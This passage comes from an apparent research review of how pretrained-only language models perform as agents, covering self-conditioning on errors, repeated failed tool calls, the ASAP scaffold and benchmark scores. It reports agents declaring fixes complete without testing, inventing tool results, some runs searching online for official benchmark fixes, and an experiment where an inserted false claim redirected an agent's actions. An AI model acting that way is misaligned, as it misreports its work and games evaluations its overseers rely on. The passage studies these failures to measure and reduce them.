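Auto-suggestive delusion depends on a hidden factor that influenced the expert's actions. Ortega and colleagues add that the effect is negligible when observations reveal enough about that factor. This should limit the problem for coding agents, which can read the whole project and run its tests. A failed test is much stronger evidence than a lever that doesn't pay. Suppose a test is 100 times as likely to fail when the fix is broken as when it works. Even if the model's own claim of success had wrongly raised the odds that the fix works sixfold, the failed test would leave those odds about 17 times lower than at the start.

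That correction happens only if the agent runs the test. In ordinary text, further testing is less likely after a statement that the fix works. In software work, delusion might therefore appear mostly as skipped checks, which METR's guidelines list among the easily fixed failures.

Unsupported claims can redirect a language model. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers interrupted an agent's reasoning on a grid task and added a sentence asserting that its second-choice action was correct. The sentence said that it came from another look at the grid, but the agent had received no new observation. If the probability of the action it was going to take was below 70%, the agent switched to the other action every time. Even at 95% or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases. However, following the sentence would be reasonable if it really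 came from another look. The experiment also doesn't show how often agents write false claims of this kind themselves.

There is less evidence that language agents improve by training on their own successes. Lauffer and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on its own successful runs, which is close to the procedure in the theorem. Its performance fell severely, even though they had filtered out runs in which it kept repeating an action or reading files. They got better results by having the model start each run and Claude finish it, then training only on Claude's part. Training on a mixture of these runs and ordinary demonstrations produced a score of 40.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.0% for a similar number of demonstrations alone. Li and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on their 4-billion-parameter model's own attempts at 293 tasks, which raised its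 score only from 11.2% to 11.6%. Neither result refutes the theorem, since neither experiment met its assumptions, but a real agent may need an expert's help to benefit from its own experience.

An ideal predictor can provably be a poor agent, but it is a conjecture that pretrained-only language models fail at agentic tasks for this reason. Ortega and colleagues argue that language models can wrongly treat their own output as evidence. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses the author of a research paper and then treats the guess as fact. Neither team tested this on a language model, and Douglas and colleagues leave it to future work.

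Language models may also be less prone to delusion than the stock example suggests. In the game that Swamy and colleagues studied, the imitator succeeded in more settings when the expert made more mistakes, because a fallible expert's choices are weaker evidence. Web text is full of wrong guesses and fixes that didn't work, so a model may have learned to give confident claims only modest weight. To test this directly, researchers could stop a pretrained-only agent whenever it claimed, without testing, that a fix worked. They could then compare the probability it assigned to the tests passing with how often they passed.

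## How earlier mistakes in the record cause later ones

An agent's mistakes stay in its context, where they can affect every later action. Experiments on long tasks have found that errors in the record make new errors more likely, even when each step is easy. The long-task and agent experiments described here all used post-trained models, so the effect persists after post-training. The evidence on how large it is in pretrained-only models is indirect.

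### A running sum with planted errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated execution by testing whether a model can carry out a plan when it is given the plan and all the knowledge it needs. They put a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words in the prompt, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the right answers are 88 and then 57. The words serve as the plan and the dictionary as the knowledge, so the model only has to work out the next total.

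The main test used post-trained Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. But by turn 15, fewer than half the runs of even the best model, Qwen3-32B, were still free of mistakes. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Falling below half by turn 15 implies an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn or less, so accuracy on the first turn was a poor predictor of accuracy on later ones.

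The accuracy of individual turns fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake didn't automatically make every later turn count as wrong. The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, so the arithmetic wasn't the problem either.

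The decline could have come from the growing length of the record or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the team replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the fraction that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the record, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, which is the effect of length. As the fraction of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell further, although the length of the record stayed the same. The team named this second effect self-conditioning.

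One explanation is that the model still predicts the most likely continuation. A list of sums with many mistakes will probably continue with another mistake. The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains correct worked examples. It resembles auto-suggestive delusion in that the model treats its own output as evidence.

To see whether this happens in more realistic work, Sinha and colleagues reviewed other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on WebShop, a shopping benchmark, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. These figures are much weaker evidence than the running-sum results because they depend on judgements about what went wrong, and nobody tested whether the runs would succeed with the early mistakes removed.

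### Remedies for self-conditioning

Larger models solved the length problem but not self-conditioning. Three post-trained models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but their accuracy fell as the fraction of errors rose. Larger models can continue for longer because they make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they do make still increase the chance of further ones.

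Reasoning before each answer worked much better. The Qwen3 models had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason in a "thinking" mode. With that mode on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning shifted the models away from continuing the text and toward giving correct answers. It may also be because the record kept only the answers from earlier turns, not the reasoning, so the models reasoned from scratch each turn. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

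Prompting Gemma3 models to think step by step made them reason, but they still self-conditioned when the record contained artificial reasoning with errors in it. When the researchers removed the earlier reasoning from the record, the models stopped reasoning, apparently because they were copying the format of their previous answers. These results suggest that training had an effect that prompting couldn't produce, but the comparison is between different model families with different records.

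Even training a model to reason doesn't always protect it from earlier mistakes. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 post-trained reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check these drafts, and asked for a new solution. On 132 hard science questions, Qwen3-32B scored 57.6% with no draft, 34.2% with one wrong draft and 23.3% with two. Stronger models' scores fell less. With one wrong draft, GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on one set of 13 competition problems, and hardly at all on some other sets. Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't restore their scores. In an arithmetic puzzle, their new answers were also structurally closer to the wrong draft than answers written without a draft were.

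Qwen3-32B thus resisted wrong totals but not wrong solutions. A wrong solution may do more harm than an old total because it gives the model a whole approach to copy. An agent's record is usually more like a solution than a total, since it contains diagnoses, plans and edits. But the drops may overstate the usual harm, because Cheng and colleagues picked problems that strong models sometimes got wrong.

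Sinha and colleagues also tried asking models to check and recalculate their previous total at every turn. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checks filled up their context and their accuracy collapsed sooner. Qwen3 models in thinking mode barely improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check itself. Majority voting, which means taking the most common of several answers at each turn, only marginally improved a Gemma3 model with 12 billion parameters. Voting can remove random errors, but all the answers are based on the same flawed record and are likely to share its bias.

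Hiding all but the most recent turns helped considerably, and the fewer turns the model could see, the better it did. This works for a running sum because the last total contains everything the model needs from the past. But a coding agent would struggle if it could no longer see the bug report or a file it had read 20 steps earlier. Shortening the history also doesn't correct a total that is already wrong.

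### Repeating a call that has just failed

Agents sometimes repeat a failed command over and over. The scaffold used by Qin and colleagues ends the run when this happens. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied this repetition in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small instruction-tuned model. The model had up to six steps for each of 24 simulated office tasks, such as looking up a contact or writing a file. It used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Gumaan varied what the scaffold did after a failed call.

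| After a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error message (standard) | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Standard, plus an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Delete the failed step | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Replace the call with a short description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
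| Standard, but block the model from writing the same call | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description and block together | 33% | 7% | 4% |

To find out why the standard record leads to repetition, Gumaan measured how likely a model was to write a given call before and after the record showed it failing. This test used six instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Let C be the context before the call, a the failed call, f the error message and n a neutral message such as "Call recorded". The change in log-probability splits into two parts:

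log P(a | C, a, f) − log P(a | C) = [log P(a | C, a, n) − log P(a | C)] + [log P(a | C, a, f) − log P(a | C, a, n)].

The first bracket is the effect of having the call in the record, and the second is the effect of learning that it failed. The total was positive for all six models, and the first bracket accounted for 83% of it. If the models had made good use of error messages, the second bracket would have been strongly negative. On average, a recorded failure multiplied the probability of each token in the failed call by about 2.8. In a choice between four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%.

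Under greedy decoding, the three SmolLM2 models would have repeated the call word for word in 27% to 43% of cases, and the other three in 3% or fewer. The effect was also weaker in larger models within each model family, so these results may not carry over to models hundreds of times the size.

Instructing the model not to repeat failed calls leaves those calls in the record, where the model can still copy them. In the probability test, the instruction did not measurably change the chance of repetition. In the full runs, the repeat rate was lower with the instruction, but with only 24 tasks the difference could easily be due to chance. The instruction helped the agent solve four more tasks, but Gumaan could not identify why.

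The theoretical case for deleting the failed step is stronger. *Why Retrying Fails* (Gumaan, 2026) uses the pⁿ formula with two error rates per call, ε₀ in a clean context and a higher ε₁ when the context still contains a failed attempt. Gumaan reports that fitting the formula to SWE-bench Verified data gave an ε₁ 7.1 times as high as ε₀. If ε₀ were 1%, leaving a failed attempt in the context would cut the success rate of a 30-call attempt from 74% to 11%.

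A clean context helps only if the next attempt can turn out differently. Deleting the failed step gives the model exactly the text it had before, and under greedy decoding the same text produces the same call. An agent that failed on its first step would then fail in the same way on the other five, so five of its six failures, or 83%, would be repeats, which is close to the observed rate of 80%. Deletion might work better with random sampling, which would vary the calls, but Gumaan tested only greedy decoding.

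Blocking the exact call and replacing it with a description both seem to have reduced repetition, though the evidence is clearer for blocking. Neither helped the agent solve more tasks. An agent that is kept from repeating a bad call still has to find a better action to recover. In one run with the block, the agent made the same bad call again with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. In 18% of its actions, the model also wrote prose where the scaffold needed a call.

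Larger models can have the opposite problem. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 open post-trained models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. After a temporary error, such as a dropped connection, the right response is usually to retry the same call. When the error appeared only in the tool's output, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters retried in at most 37% of cases.

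Deleting the failed exchange also caused a problem in this study, because Llama models then often failed to stop when they should have. Keeping the exchange and adding a message with advice on whether to retry, correct the call or stop avoided this problem. On one benchmark, this raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. On another, it made no measurable difference. Part of the gain may have come simply from telling the model what to do next.

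### Which parts of a simple task break down

A single score for a long task may not show which part went wrong. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave a ledger of 400 records to Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model, with its thinking mode off. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's answers stayed in its context, and Serval scored each part separately in 20 runs on each of two machines.

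The counter was right at all 8,000 steps on both machines. On the first machine, errors in copying and adding stayed between about 0.4% and 0.5% per step. Recognition of duplicates got worse, with the rate of first errors rising from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. Some of this increase was due to the experiment's design, because codes that came back after 150 or 300 steps could appear only late in a run. For codes that came back within 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it. But it reported new codes as duplicates once before step 200 and 39 times after.

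Serval then inserted irrelevant text before every record. The counter, which had been perfect, now failed in all 20 runs on both machines. On the second machine, 5,072 of its 8,000 values were wrong. Copying and adding showed no clear change, although the data didn't rule out a moderate increase in errors. A list of the codes seen so far reduced errors on duplicates but also made the counter fail in every run.

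Many of the wrong counter values may have resulted from a single mistake. When Serval changed one value in the record to a number that was 10 too high, the model kept correctly adding one to the wrong number in all 20 runs. Such inherited errors differ from self-conditioning, in which past errors make new ones more likely, and Sinha and colleagues designed their scoring to exclude them. Real agents are exposed to both problems. An agent that misidentifies the faulty file may make every later edit competently without fixing the fault.

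A reminder of the correct count before every message corrected the counter within two steps in all 20 runs. It also prevented every counter error in 200-step runs with irrelevant text, where the counter otherwise failed in 15 of 20 runs. Neutral text of the same length didn't help. A single reminder was less reliable. Of 15 runs that received one after their first counter error, 8 recovered for at least five steps, and 4 of those later went wrong again. The method requires a source of correct answers. A coding scaffold could report the current test results at every step, but it usually can't check whether the agent's diagnosis is correct.

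### Indirect evidence on pretrained-only models

If self-conditioning comes from learning to continue text, it should be at least as strong in pretrained-only models, which have learned nothing else. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) compared three pretrained-only models with their instruction-tuned versions on simple factual questions. Before a question such as "Which country is Tokyo in?", they inserted a true but irrelevant sentence, a false answer, or the model's own earlier answer.

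| Model | Average loss of accuracy, pretrained-only | Average loss of accuracy, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 25.5 points | 15.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9 points | 9.5 points |
| Mistral-7B | 13.5 points | 4.5 points |

The two Llama models make the fairest comparison because both answered about 79% of the questions correctly with nothing inserted. After a false answer was inserted, accuracy fell to 22.4% for the pretrained-only model and 55.3% for the instruction-tuned one. Yet the log-probability of the inserted sentence rose by almost the same amount in both, an average of 2.11 per token before instruction tuning and 2.14 after. Instruction tuning seems to have left the tendency to copy in place but made the model less likely to repeat the false answer.

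These tests used single questions, and the researchers supplied the false answers. When the inserted sentence was the model's own earlier answer, none of the pretrained-only models lost more than 4 points. Some of the larger losses may also have little to do with accepting a false statement. The pretrained-only Gemma model dropped from 57.0% to 7.6% after a true sentence about a different subject, perhaps because it continued the text without answering the question. The comparison gives a reason to expect that mistakes in the record harm pretrained-only agents more, but it doesn't show how much more.

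## Running six untuned models on real software and search tasks

A year after publishing *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025), eight of its nine authors ran six pretrained-only models on software bugs, terminal tasks and research questions. The best model fixed 39% of the bugs in an average run. *APTBench* had described it as "not feasible" to test such models on real multi-turn tasks from start to finish, because they struggle with complex instructions. For the new tests, the researchers mostly changed the text that the models had to continue, so the results help to separate trouble with the format from deeper weaknesses.

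### Agent skills as exam questions

APTBench converts records of successful work into questions that a model trained only to predict text can answer. The software part has 3,727 questions about setting up projects and fixing bugs, and the research part has 2,255 about searching the web and writing reports. Most are multiple choice. In the rest, the model has to complete a text, for instance by writing the next terminal command.

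A typical question comes from the middle of an agent's bug fix. The prompt contains three solved examples, the record of the run so far and several possible next steps. In one case, the options include running a script again to see whether the bug is gone, changing a method called estimate_type so that it returns the right integers, and checking whether the edit might affect other tests. The right answer is to run the script, since that is what the agent did next. The wrong options come from later steps of the same run, so they are sensible but premature. The prompt ends with an opening bracket, so the natural continuation is the letter of an option.

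The team wanted such questions because the usual tests of pretrained-only models poorly predict how well their post-trained versions will do as agents. The team found that scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and short programs correlated weakly, and mostly negatively, with later scores on agent benchmarks. Six models had almost the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, but their post-trained versions differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

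APTBench scores were much better predictors. NVIDIA researchers checked this independently in *Before They Can Solve*, using ten pretrained-only models and post-trained releases from the same families. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 would mean they have no linear relationship.

| Test of the pretrained-only model | Correlation with the post-trained model's SWE-bench Verified score |
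|---|---|
| APTBench, research questions | 0.96 |
| APTBench, software questions | 0.94 |
| CRUXEval-O, predicting a program's output | 0.81 |
| RepoBench, completing code within a project | 0.69 |
| MBPP, writing short programs | 0.15 |
| HumanEval, writing short programs | −0.37 |

Tests like HumanEval, the 164 problems on which Chen and colleagues tested Codex, may predict so little because current models' scores on them are close together. The ten models scored between 67% and 86% on MBPP, while their post-trained versions scored between 39% and 81% on SWE-bench Verified.

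With only ten models, these correlations are rough, and a high one doesn't mean that the questions measure what they seem to. The research questions involve no programming, yet they predicted coding scores slightly better than the software questions did. NVIDIA's researchers also ran an automated review of 1,682 of the software questions and judged 43.2% invalid because the official answer was wrong or another option was just as good. In one question, two options had identical text, but only one counted as correct. The researchers rejected 133 of the 147 questions about handling setup errors, but scores on that set still correlated at 0.87 with later agent performance. This may be because some models are better at almost everything, including guessing the intended answer to a faulty question.

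The questions closest to real agentic work were among the worst predictors, with a correlation of 0.39. In these questions, the model must give the next command in a bug fix and match the recorded command exactly, so a different command that works just as well counts as wrong. GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion parameters, got none of them right, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air got 27%. GLM-4.5 can write commands, since it fixed 16% to 20% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified when the same team later ran it as an agent.

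### Starting from the task statement alone

NVIDIA's researchers also tested six pretrained-only models on SWE-bench Verified without giving them any record of earlier steps to continue. Five solved nothing, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose post-trained release scores 80.6% on the same benchmark. The sixth, Qwen3.5-35B, had a pass@1 of 20.2%. The researchers thought this result had more to do with its familiarity with agent-style text than with its coding ability.

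Other tests in *Before They Can Solve* help explain how such runs go wrong. These tests presented an agent's run as a plain transcript ending with the label that introduces a tool call, so the model only had to write the call. One model continued in prose 48% of the time, and in more than half of those cases it invented a tool result or a user message. This is normal for a text predictor, since a transcript usually continues with more transcript. Adding a line that asked for a single edit didn't fix the problem. Most of the outputs that the scaffold still couldn't read repeated that line.

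It helped more to write the first characters of the tool call for the model, so that prose no longer fit as a continuation. On eight test cases, the scaffold could then parse 50% of outputs, up from 27%, and 27% of outputs edited the code, up from 10%. Having the model write a short plan before each action lowered the parseable share from 56% to 38%, apparently because the plan gave the model more text to continue.

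### Continuing a run that is already under way

Qin and colleagues' 2026 method, ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation), gives a pretrained-only model a text to continue instead of the system prompt and chat format that post-trained models expect. It formats the run as a document in which each step has a Markdown heading, followed by reasoning in ordinary prose and a command between XML tags. The scaffold then adds the command's output between separate tags.

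Here is a short invented run in this format, based on the date-parsing bug from the introduction:

```
  ## Thinking
  The crash happens in parse_date. I'll look at how it starts.

  <bash>
  grep -n -A 2 "def parse_date" src/parser.py
  </bash>

  <observation>
  41:def parse_date(text):
  42-    if text[0] == "-":
  43-        raise ValueError("negative year")
  </observation>

  ## Thinking
  An empty string has no first character. I'll return early.

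  <bash>
  sed -i '41a\    if text == "": return None' src/parser.py
  </bash>

  <observation>
  </observation>

  ## Thinking
  Now I'll run the tests.

  <bash>
  pytest tests/test_parser.py
  </bash>

  <observation>
  12 passed
  </observation>

  ## Thinking
  The tests pass, so the fix is complete.

  <submit/>
```

In ASAP, the first three steps of each record come from a post-trained model's run on the same task, and the pretrained-only model takes over at the fourth. For each task, the team picked a run at random from a pool produced by three post-trained models, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M2.7, and gave all six pretrained-only models the same opening from it. The borrowed steps demonstrate the format, but they may also list the project's files or open a relevant one. The team checked that they didn't contain the fix. It also tried longer openings, but some of them revealed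 parts of the solution.

The scaffold intervenes in two situations. If the model tries to submit before it has edited anything, the scaffold rejects the submission and reminds the model to edit at least one source file. If the model gets stuck repeating an action, the scaffold skips the repeated action and suggests a different approach. Each hint can appear only once per run. If the model submits without an edit again, the scaffold accepts the empty patch. If the model gets stuck repeating an action again, the run ends.

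### Scores on software and search tasks

Each model made eight attempts at every task. For SWE-bench Verified, the team adapted two existing scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands. The "8 of 8" columns show how many of the 500 tasks a model solved in all eight attempts.

| Model | SWE-agent pass@1 | SWE-agent pass@8 | SWE-agent 8 of 8 | OpenHands pass@1 | OpenHands pass@8 | OpenHands 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
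| Qwen3-30B | 7.38% | 24.20% | 0 | 4.00% | 14.40% | 0 |
| Gemma4-26B | 7.12% | 23.00% | 0 | 4.67% | 18.20% | 0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 15.97% | 41.40% | 4 | 19.73% | 44.80% | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85% | 46.60% | 16 | 32.95% | 55.40% | 51 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.23% | 56.20% | 67 | 39.23% | 61.80% | 69 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.70% | 59.40% | 82 | 37.52% | 60.80% | 70 |

All six models could fix some real bugs, but the weaker ones did so inconsistently. With SWE-agent, Qwen3-30B solved 121 tasks at least once but none every time. MiMo-V2.5 solved 297 at least once and 82 every time.

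Some models' scores depended heavily on the scaffold. Qwen3.5-9B solved one and a half times as many tasks with OpenHands as with SWE-agent, while Qwen3-30B's score was almost 50% lower with OpenHands. The models ranked similarly under both scaffolds, so the test is more useful for comparing pretrained-only models than for measuring what any one of them can do.

Qwen3.5-9B beat GLM-4.5, which has about 40 times as many parameters, so size doesn't explain the ranking. Pretraining data is a likelier explanation. Qin and colleagues had already found that Qwen3-4B scored 59% higher on APTBench's software questions than SmolLM3-3B, a model of similar size and design. They attributed such differences to whether developers had prepared the pretraining data with agents in mind. The six models had no post-training, but the pretraining data for some of them may have included many records of agents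 at work.

The scores were closer together on the other two benchmarks. The "8 of 8" columns are out of 89 tasks for Terminal-Bench and 830 questions for BrowseComp-Plus.

| Model | Terminal-Bench pass@1 | Terminal-Bench pass@8 | Terminal-Bench 8 of 8 | BrowseComp-Plus pass@1 | BrowseComp-Plus pass@8 | BrowseComp-Plus 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 13.76% | 20.22% | 5 | 17.36% | 32.89% | 29 |
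| Gemma4-26B | 12.50% | 20.22% | 4 | 14.64% | 30.72% | 20 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.01% | 33.71% | 6 | 23.34% | 37.47% | 80 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19.80% | 30.34% | 10 | 20.53% | 34.94% | 54 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26.69% | 44.94% | 11 | 26.31% | 43.01% | 97 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 25.84% | 41.57% | 10 | 29.44% | 46.51% | 125 |

The two weakest models did better on these benchmarks than on SWE-bench Verified, and the two strongest did worse. Qwen3-30B scored twice as high on Terminal-Bench as the 6.7% that NVIDIA's researchers list for the post-trained Nemotron-Nano. The models and scaffolds differ, but the result is surprising enough to raise the question of how much of each task the borrowed steps had already completed. A terminal task may need only a handful of commands, and a strong model's first three searches may find the key document. The team measured the effect of the borrowed steps only on SWE-bench Verified,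 so the scores on the other two benchmarks are harder to interpret.

According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the benchmark's tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, so a model may have seen the fixes during pretraining. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers stop relying on the benchmark. Its *為何 SWE-bench Verified 不再衡量頂尖編碼能力* ("Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding ability", 2026) gives faulty tests and growing contamination of this kind as the reasons. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had tests that reject correct solutions. Memorised fixes would raise the scores in the table and faulty tests would lower them, and both would also affect post-trained models.

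Looking up answers online could have inflated the models' scores only slightly. Qin and colleagues searched the commands in all 24,000 SWE-agent runs and found attempts to use the network in 144. Only 17 seemed to be looking for the official fix. Even if all 17 had succeeded only because of what they found, no model's pass@1 would have been inflated by more than 0.23 points.

### What the format and the borrowed steps contribute

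To find out which parts of ASAP mattered, the team ran its two strongest models on 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Verified tasks, three times each. The first four rows of the table compare formats, and the last two show the standard format with fewer borrowed steps.

| Version | Qwen3.5-35B pass@1 | Qwen3.5-35B pass@3 | MiMo-V2.5 pass@1 | MiMo-V2.5 pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.33% | 13% | 14.67% | 30% |
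| Markdown only | 21.67% | 35% | 30.67% | 47% |
| XML only | 27.00% | 38% | 38.00% | 52% |
| Markdown and XML, three borrowed steps (standard) | 33.00% | 50% | 42.00% | 59% |
| Standard format, one borrowed step | 27.67% | 43% | 32.00% | 53% |
| Standard format, no borrowed steps | 24.00% | 41% | 28.00% | 46% |

Qwen3.5-35B did very poorly when it had to use JSON, a strict data format that many scaffolds use for tool calls. It solved nearly eight times as many tasks when the format resembled an ordinary technical document. In JSON, a command that spans several lines has to be written as a single string, with a code for each line break and a backslash before each double quotation mark. One slip can make the whole step unreadable. A tester who had tried only JSON would have concluded that the model was about as poor an agent as raw GPT-4, which scored 5% in METR's test.

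The pattern of successes also suggests that JSON hid some of Qwen3.5-35B's ability. In JSON, a pass@1 of 4.33% over 300 runs means 13 successes, and a pass@3 of 13% means that they fell on 13 different tasks, so the model never solved the same task twice. In the standard format, it had 99 successes on 50 tasks. If JSON had only restricted the model to the easiest tasks, it should have solved some of them repeatedly. The 13 successes look more like runs that happened to escape formatting trouble.

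The borrowed steps had a smaller effect. Without them, Qwen3.5-35B kept about 73% of its standard score and MiMo-V2.5 kept 67%, so both models could do much of the work from the task statement alone if the format suited them. With only 100 tasks, the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but both models improved with one borrowed step and again with three.

The reason the steps help is less clear. Qin and colleagues present them mainly as a demonstration of the format, but one step shows the whole format. If the steps helped only by showing it, most of the gain should have come from the first one. Instead, Qwen3.5-35B gained 3.7 points from the first step and 5.3 from the next two, and MiMo-V2.5 gained 4 and then 10. More examples may make a model follow the format more reliably, but the later steps may also have helped by pointing the model to the right part of the project.

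Using a second set of borrowed steps, written by GLM-5.3-Flash, changed no score by more than 3 points, so the results don't depend much on which strong model wrote the opening. However, any competent agent would probably begin by looking for the relevant files, so both sets could contain the same kind of help. Borrowing three steps from an unrelated task would separate the effect of seeing the format from the effect of learning about the bug, since those steps would show only the format.

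The team didn't test the hints separately, though a similar instruction seemed to help the very small model in Gumaan's experiment. In ASAP, the hints didn't eliminate the problem they were meant to fix, since about a quarter of Qwen3.5-35B's runs and a third of MiMo-V2.5's still ended with an empty patch.

Qwen3.5-35B is the only model with results both under ASAP and in NVIDIA's test from the task statement alone, so it allows a rough estimate of how much of the gap to a post-trained model comes from the testing method. It solved 20.2% of SWE-bench Verified in NVIDIA's test and 34.2% under ASAP with SWE-agent. Its post-trained version has a reported score of 69.2%, but reached only 49.4% when the ASAP team ran it with SWE-agent. ASAP closed 29% of the gap to the reported score and 48% of the gap to the ASAP team's score. Part of that gain came from the borrowed steps, so the format and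 hints alone closed less. The estimate also doesn't compare the format with JSON, and that comparison would make the format look far more important.

The ASAP team didn't run the five models that solved nothing in NVIDIA's test, but NVIDIA's researchers also tested those models with much more help. They replayed a strong agent's successful run up to the decisive step, the edit after which the tests passed for the first time. The pretrained-only model then had up to three steps to write its own fix, with the start of each action already filled in. On 98 SWE-bench Verified tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 68% at least once in eight attempts, and Nemotron-Nano solved 18%. All of these tasks had a known successful run, which probably made them easier than average, and the strong agent had often already found the faulty code. Even so, a lack of programming knowledge doesn't explain a score of zero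 for a model that can write the fix at that point.

Qwen3.5-35B solved 52% of the tasks in this test, slightly below its 56% over eight attempts under ASAP, where it had borrowed only three steps. The tasks and formats differ, but this test's three-step limit may have lowered the score because it left the model little room to run the tests and correct a bad edit. ASAP allowed up to 30 steps.

### Successes that don't repeat

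A better format and a good start still left the models unreliable. One way to measure this is to ask how often a model that has solved a task will solve it again. For two attempts at the same task,

P(both succeed) = 2 × pass@1 − pass@2,

because adding the two single-attempt chances counts the cases where both succeed twice. Dividing by pass@1 gives the chance that a success will repeat. With SWE-agent, Qwen3-30B had a pass@1 of 7.38% and a pass@2 of 12.32%, so it solved 2.44% of tasks in both of two attempts. After one success, it had only a 33% chance of another. For Gemma4-26B the figure was 34%, for GLM-4.5 47% and for Qwen3.5-9B 60%. The two strongest models, Qwen3.5-35B and MiMo-V2.5, repeated a success 75% and 77% of the time.

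The six models were almost equally consistent on Terminal-Bench. They repeated their successes between 74% and 81% of the time, and Qwen3-30B was among the most consistent at 79%. A pretrained-only model can thus be consistent on one kind of work and erratic on another. Bug fixes may require more steps after the borrowed opening, which would give a weak model more chances to go wrong. The Terminal-Bench tasks that the weaker models solved may also have been much easier for them than the rest.

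Post-trained agents are unreliable too. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete* reports that current coding agents are two to three times as likely to solve a task at least once in three attempts as to solve it all three times. A similar ratio, calculated from the ASAP scores for pretrained-only models using SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, is about 2.2 for Qwen3.5-35B and at least 13 for Qwen3-30B. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But Qwen3.5-35B was about as consistent on the tasks it could solve as current agents are on the tasks they can solve, while Qwen3-30B was far less consistent.

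## How the same models behave after post-training

Qwen3.5-35B and MiMo-V2.5, the two strongest pretrained-only models in the ASAP tests, also have post-trained releases. Qin and colleagues ran these on SWE-bench Verified and compared how the two versions of each model worked. Post-training raised the share of tasks solved from 34% to 49% for Qwen3.5-35B and from 38% to 74% for MiMo-V2.5.

For MiMo-V2.5's post-training, Xiaomi lists supervised fine-tuning, agentic post-training, reinforcement learning and multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes MOPD as using reinforcement learning to train separate teacher models for fields such as coding, search and mathematics, then having a single student learn from all of them. "On-policy" means that the student learns from its own attempts, so the method partly resembles DAgger. The comparison can't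 separate the effects of these stages.

### Testing, recovering and finishing

All figures in the table are percentages. The pretrained-only versions ran under ASAP with SWE-agent, and the post-trained versions used the original SWE-agent scaffold.

| Behaviour | Qwen3.5-35B before | Qwen3.5-35B after | MiMo-V2.5 before | MiMo-V2.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 34.23 | 49.40 | 37.70 | 74.00 |
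| Made a valid edit to the source code | 69.99 | 79.41 | 62.12 | 96.34 |
| Ran tests | 85.90 | 96.80 | 76.80 | 99.77 |
| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 31.80 | 63.78 | 28.28 | 57.27 |
| Submitted explicitly | 20.57 | 52.17 | 26.81 | 89.02 |
| Ended with an empty patch | 22.63 | 13.04 | 34.67 | 1.60 |
| Changed exactly the files in the official fix | 44.92 | 61.05 | 57.42 | 72.09 |

The pretrained-only models skipped testing altogether in only 14% and 23% of runs but failed in more than 60%, so if auto-suggestive delusion shows up as skipped checks, it can't explain most of their failures. However, a run counts as tested even if the model never tested its last edit.

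The pretrained-only models were much worse at using test results. After a failed test, they made a valid new edit only about 30% of the time, compared with about 60% for the post-trained versions. This is the most direct sign in the table that post-training improves recovery. But a valid edit may still be wrong, and the two versions faced different failures because each tested its own work. A fair measure of recovery would give both versions the same failed test.

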